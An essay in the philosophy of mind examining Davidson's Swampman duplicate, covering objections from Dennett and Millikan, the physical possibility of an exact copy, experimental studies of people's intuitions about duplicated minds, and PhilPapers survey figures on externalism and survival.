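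Dennett also thinks that such cases are too easy to invent. He asks whether a cow's offspring would be a shark if it matched one atom for atom, and expects a biologist to treat the question as a joke. He also asks whether water would be ice if a demon turned it solid at room temperature by smiling at it, and thinks this question is too silly to answer.

Dennett prefers to ask about magnets. We could define a magnet as something that attracts iron, or as something whose atoms line up inside it in a certain way. A philosopher might then ask what physicists would call an object that had only one of these features. Dennett replies that physicists who found such an object would have far more important worries than its name, because their whole picture of magnetism depends on the two features going together. Similarly, he says that if he came across something that plausibly had beliefs but lacked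 the sort of inner structure he thinks beliefs need, his theory of mind would be wrong, and he would not much care what to call the creature.

This is a fair complaint about Block's machine, but Swampman doesn't break any regularity of that kind. Scientists would predict that a body with a brain like Davidson's would behave as Davidson did. Swampman is more like a rock magnetised by lightning. This can really happen, and people still call the rock a magnet despite its odd origin. The cow-shark is different, because biologists who classify animals by descent would say it isn't a shark.

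Questions about things with strange origins can have good answers, which depend on whether origin is part of what makes something a member of the kind in question. We can't learn just by imagining Swampman whether understanding depends on origin, as being a shark does, or doesn't, as being a magnet does. That takes an argument, such as Davidson's about interpretation or Papineau's comparison with the discovery that water is H2O.

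### Whether the dispute is only about words

Millikan thinks anyone who argues about Swampman has to show that the argument isn't merely about words. William James's campers, who argued about whether a man had gone round a squirrel, were using "go round" in two senses. One meant passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, and the other meant passing its front, sides and back. The two nearly always go together, so nobody had needed to choose between them before. Thinking about one's wife also has several features that normally come together, but Swampman has some of them without the others.

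Millikan's other example is the nineteenth-century argument about unconscious thought. Part of the argument concerned a real discovery, that a state could have many of the usual effects of a thought without the thinker being aware of it. But some people also felt that "unconscious thought" was a contradiction, and Millikan thinks they had no good reason to. If a state is like a thought in every other way that matters to us, we can call it one. Someone could say the same about thoughts without a past. Millikan doesn't, because she believes that no science could cover both Swampman and ordinary people.

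A simple way to find out whether a dispute is about words is to stop using the disputed word and see what the two sides still disagree about. Suppose they disagree about whether a copy of a pianist has a skill. They agree that the copy has never practised, but that it will hit the right notes and work round a sticking key. It is hard to find anything left for them to argue about. The question of whether a scanned copy "remembers" the original's lessons is similar, if we set aside whether the copy is the same person.

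The question of whether Swampman has any thoughts at all is harder to dismiss as a question about words. People who agreed about every particle in its body could still disagree about whether killing it would end someone's plans and hopes. Nobody would accept that adding a condition about the past to the definition of "thought" had made it all right to kill Swampman.

### Whether the story makes sense

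Some critics think an exact copy is impossible, in which case there is nothing to have intuitions about. Biologists told Millikan that the right amino acids don't stick together when they happen to collide, so a large molecule such as haemoglobin doesn't form that way. It forms only through a long chain of reactions in the right order, with the right catalysts arriving when they are needed.

Physicists seem to offer a way round this, but the resulting body would run backwards. As Millikan understands them, physical processes could run in either direction in time, so an isolated system would retrace its past if we reversed the motion of everything in it. Suppose Davidson dies in the swamp and rots until nobody could tell his remains from the mud. Mud whose particles moved in exactly the opposite way would slowly assemble itself into a body. Its cells would get younger, its eyes would give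 out light, and its most recent "memories" would be of movements it was about to make. Contact with surroundings that were running forwards might destroy it.

Millikan offers this as comic relief, but there is a reply. A backward-running Davidson sealed in a pool of still, lukewarm mud would need heat and other energy to flow back into his body in a perfectly coordinated way to keep going. The mud won't supply this, so he would soon break down and dissolve. If the motion of every particle in the pool were then reversed, the mud would come together to form a body that runs forwards, because it is the reverse of one that ran backwards. Its haemoglobin wouldn't need a cell to build it, since it would form by the exact reverse of falling apart. This is absurdly improbable, but the physics that produced Millikan's backward Swampman also allows a forward one.

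*Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* instead questions the assumption that Swampman would walk calmly home, following Wittgenstein's advice to look for the mistake in the step that seems most innocent. When lightning strikes, Davidson's brain has registered his location, his posture and the tree in front of him. Swampman's brain contains the same information, but it is wrong because Swampman is in another part of the swamp. The paper adds that people live in a present that lasts for a short while, and that a being which has existed for no time at all is not yet in any present. It concludes that Swampman would begin life in complete confusion and might be permanently insane, so anyone could tell it from Davidson.

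According to the paper, Swampman would be much more deeply disoriented than a man whom the lightning had knocked out and thrown across the swamp, because Swampman would have arisen in its new place all at once without ever having moved there. This is a reply to the obvious objection that Swampman, like the man, would be disoriented for a moment and then recover. On this view, the only remedy is to put Swampman exactly where Davidson was and give it Davidson's past, but then "Swampman" is just another name for Davidson.

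An easier remedy is to put the copy in matching surroundings, because people's senses tell them only what is around them, not their absolute position. Suppose the copy appears in a distant swamp, in front of a tree that looks just like the one in front of the original, in the same light and with the same ground under its feet. Nothing it sees or feels will conflict with what its brain has registered. Alternatively, the original could be fast asleep when it is copied.

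The point about time assumes that an exact match at one instant leaves out motion. But a physicist who describes a system at an instant gives each particle's velocity as well as its position, and an exact copy has to match in both. Signals are therefore already travelling along the copy's nerves, and its brain contains traces of the second the original has just lived through. In matching surroundings, its body will do what the original's would have done, apart from differences due to chance. Anyone who thinks the copy would go mad has to explain why the laws of nature would apply differently to the two bodies. According to the paper, its argument needs only a metaphorical sense in which Swampman is not yet in motion, but it is hard to see how this could affect what a body does.

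The paper corrects a careless point in the original story. A copy that matches its original at one moment is guaranteed to behave the same way only if its surroundings match too. The paper also mentions that Davidson apparently came to regret inventing Swampman.

### What people expect a machine to copy

If the story makes sense, we can ask whether people agree about it. Psychologists have studied what children and adults expect of duplicates, though most of these studies involve machines that make copies by scanning.

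In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012) showed five- and six-year-olds a machine that seemed to duplicate a live hamster, though a hidden experimenter supplied a second hamster that looked the same. The children first learned that the hamster had a blue heart, a broken tooth and a marble in its stomach. They also showed it a picture, whispered their names to it and tickled it, so that it would have something to remember. They thought the second hamster had more of the first one's physical features than of its memories. They also thought the machine was less likely to copy the hamster's memories than to copy events recorded on a digital camera, so they did not simply doubt that information could be copied. When the first hamster had a name, they expected even fewer of its memories to carry over.

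In *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, Forstmann and Burgmer (2015) adapted this for adults in eight studies. Participants read about a machine that scans an object down to its atoms and builds a "100% identical copy". They learned six physical facts about a laboratory hamster called Jimmy, such as his limp, and six mental ones, such as his fear of a cruel intern and his vivid memory of his sister. They then rated whether each fact was true of the copy, from 1 ("definitely no") through 4 ("undecided") to 7 ("definitely yes"). Other versions replaced the hamster with a scientist or a robot, or had the machine take the original apart.

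| What the machine made | Participants | Average rating, physical facts | Average rating, mental facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a hamster, with names | 98 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Copy of a hamster, without names | 58 | 5.63 | 4.45 |
| Copy of a human scientist | 67 | 6.26 | 4.92 |
| Copy of a robot | 55 | 5.93 | 5.94 (facts about its computing) |
| Hamster rebuilt from new molecules, original destroyed | 83 | 6.15 | 5.30 |
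| Hamster rebuilt from its own molecules | 67 | 6.47 | 6.10 |

Forstmann and Burgmer conclude that adults intuitively think of the mind as separate from the body, a view philosophers call dualism. The robot is a good control because it suggests that people were not just rating copies lower on whatever was more complicated. Some participants may have doubted that the machine worked perfectly, but the gap remained among the 29 people in the first study who gave the copy full credit for its physical features.

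The averages are more moderate than the conclusion suggests. A rating of 3.91 is close to "undecided", and people leaned towards thinking that the copied scientist had the original's mental features. Some of the doubts may also have had causes other than dualism. The copy never met Jimmy's sister, so a philosopher who thinks the mind is entirely physical could deny that it remembered her. In the first study, one of the mental facts was that Jimmy reacted to his name, but the copy was called Bert.

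The last two rows of the table give a better reason to distrust people's intuitions. The machine built the same hamster both times, but people thought more of its mind survived when the machine used the original molecules. One molecule of water is exactly like another, and none of the theories of content discussed so far makes understanding depend on which ones a brain contains. If the choice of molecules affects people's judgements, other irrelevant details may affect them too.

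The judgements also changed with how people were thinking. In one study, 73 people answered while remembering either the string "n63#m1Q" or the easier "1234567". The gap between physical and mental ratings for the copy was 1.77 points with the hard string and 0.90 with the easy one. In two other studies, with 56 and 108 German students, the gap was larger among those who had just written about a time when their intuition served them well than among those who had written about careful reasoning. Forstmann and Burgmer infer that people are dualists by default and partly correct this view when they have the chance to think. If so, a quick judgement about a copy deserves less weight than a considered one.

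Berent (2023), in *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*, avoids the problem about remembering a sister. She asked 240 adults to suppose that scientists could grow a replica of an adult's body that preserved every aspect of the body and brain, and to judge whether psychological traits from a list of 80 would emerge in it. Half of the traits were actions and emotions, such as walking and anger. The other half concerned knowledge and belief, such as having the concept of a person or forming sentences, and didn't depend on any particular event in someone's past. Participants thought the replica was less likely to have the traits concerning knowledge and belief.

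Those traits are the closest any of these studies comes to understanding. Berent takes the result as a sign of dualism, arguing that people easily connect anger with a face and walking with legs but don't connect a concept with any part of the body. But in a separate experiment, Berent found that 242 people mostly denied that knowledge and beliefs were inborn, so some people may have doubted that a newly grown replica would have concepts because it had never learned any. That reasoning is closer to Davidson's view than to dualism, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

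People do not all share these intuitions equally. In Berent's sample, men were more likely than women to expect knowledge and beliefs to appear in the replica. People who did better on a test of working out what others believe tended to be more dualist, though the correlation was modest (0.24). Northeastern University's *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* describes another of Berent's studies, in which autistic participants expected thoughts to carry over to a replica more than other participants did. In *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues asked people in six populations, some of them non-Western, what would continue after death. Participants expected knowledge and desires to continue more often than bodily states, but most of their answers were not dualist.

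In *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* (2023), Berent responds to philosophers who argue that conscious experience cannot be physical because it seems so different from anything physical. She says human psychology could make it seem different whether or not it is, which weakens their argument without showing that their conclusion is false. Similarly, if dualism makes people doubt that a replica has concepts, their doubt doesn't support Davidson and Millikan, because neither thinks the copy is missing an immaterial mind. Davidson's and Millikan's theories could still be right, even if many people would agree with them about copies for a bad reason.

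### What philosophers think

Philosophers have thought about these cases for longer than most participants in experiments, but they do not agree either. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited to take the PhilPapers survey in late 2020, 1,785 completed it. Most of those invited worked in philosophy departments in English-speaking countries, and the rest worked elsewhere but published in English. The percentages below, from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, are the shares who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Some rows add up to more than 100 because people could choose more than one answer.

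| Question | Answers | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Is a teletransporter that uses new matter survival or death? | Death 40%, survival 35%, other 26% | 1,575 |
| Is internalism or externalism true of mental content? | Externalism 58%, internalism 26%, other 24% | 1,514 |
| Does the Chinese room understand? | No 67%, yes 18%, other 15% | 1,031 |
| If a digital emulation replaced your brain, would that be survival or death? | Death 54%, survival 27%, other 19% | 1,016 |
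| What makes thoughts be about things? | Causes or biological purposes 35%, interpretation 15%, nothing more basic 14%, conscious experience 13%, inference 9%, other 29% | 717 |

These figures don't show whether philosophers think Swampman understands anything. Externalists outnumber internalists by more than two to one, but someone can agree with Putnam about Twin Earth and still think that Swampman has thoughts. Two thirds of those who answered deny that the Chinese room understands, yet Searle, who invented it, thought that an exact duplicate of the brain's causes could produce the same effects. A philosopher who expects to die in the teletransporter can also believe that the replica on Mars will understand everything the traveller did.

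The last question in the table comes closest to separating the two sides, but philosophers who gave similar answers to it still disagreed about Swampman. Fodor and Millikan disagreed, although both explained content by causes or biological purposes. So did Davidson and Lewis, who both appealed to interpretation.

The survey also asked which philosophical methods are useful. About 49 per cent favoured intuition-based philosophy and 29 per cent were against it.

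Philosophers report different intuitions about Davidson's story, so it would be useful to survey people about it directly. Ludwig finds that his intuitions do not settle whether Swampman thinks, and Jackman finds it natural to say that it does. If nearly everyone sided with Jackman, that would be good evidence of how people use the word "think", and a problem for anyone who claimed that a theory like Davidson's matched the ordinary idea of thinking. It would be much weaker evidence about what Swampman's thoughts were about, or whether it had any. Three hundred years ago, a survey would probably have found that most people called whales fish. That would have shown how people used the word "fish", but not that whales are more closely related to cows than to cod.
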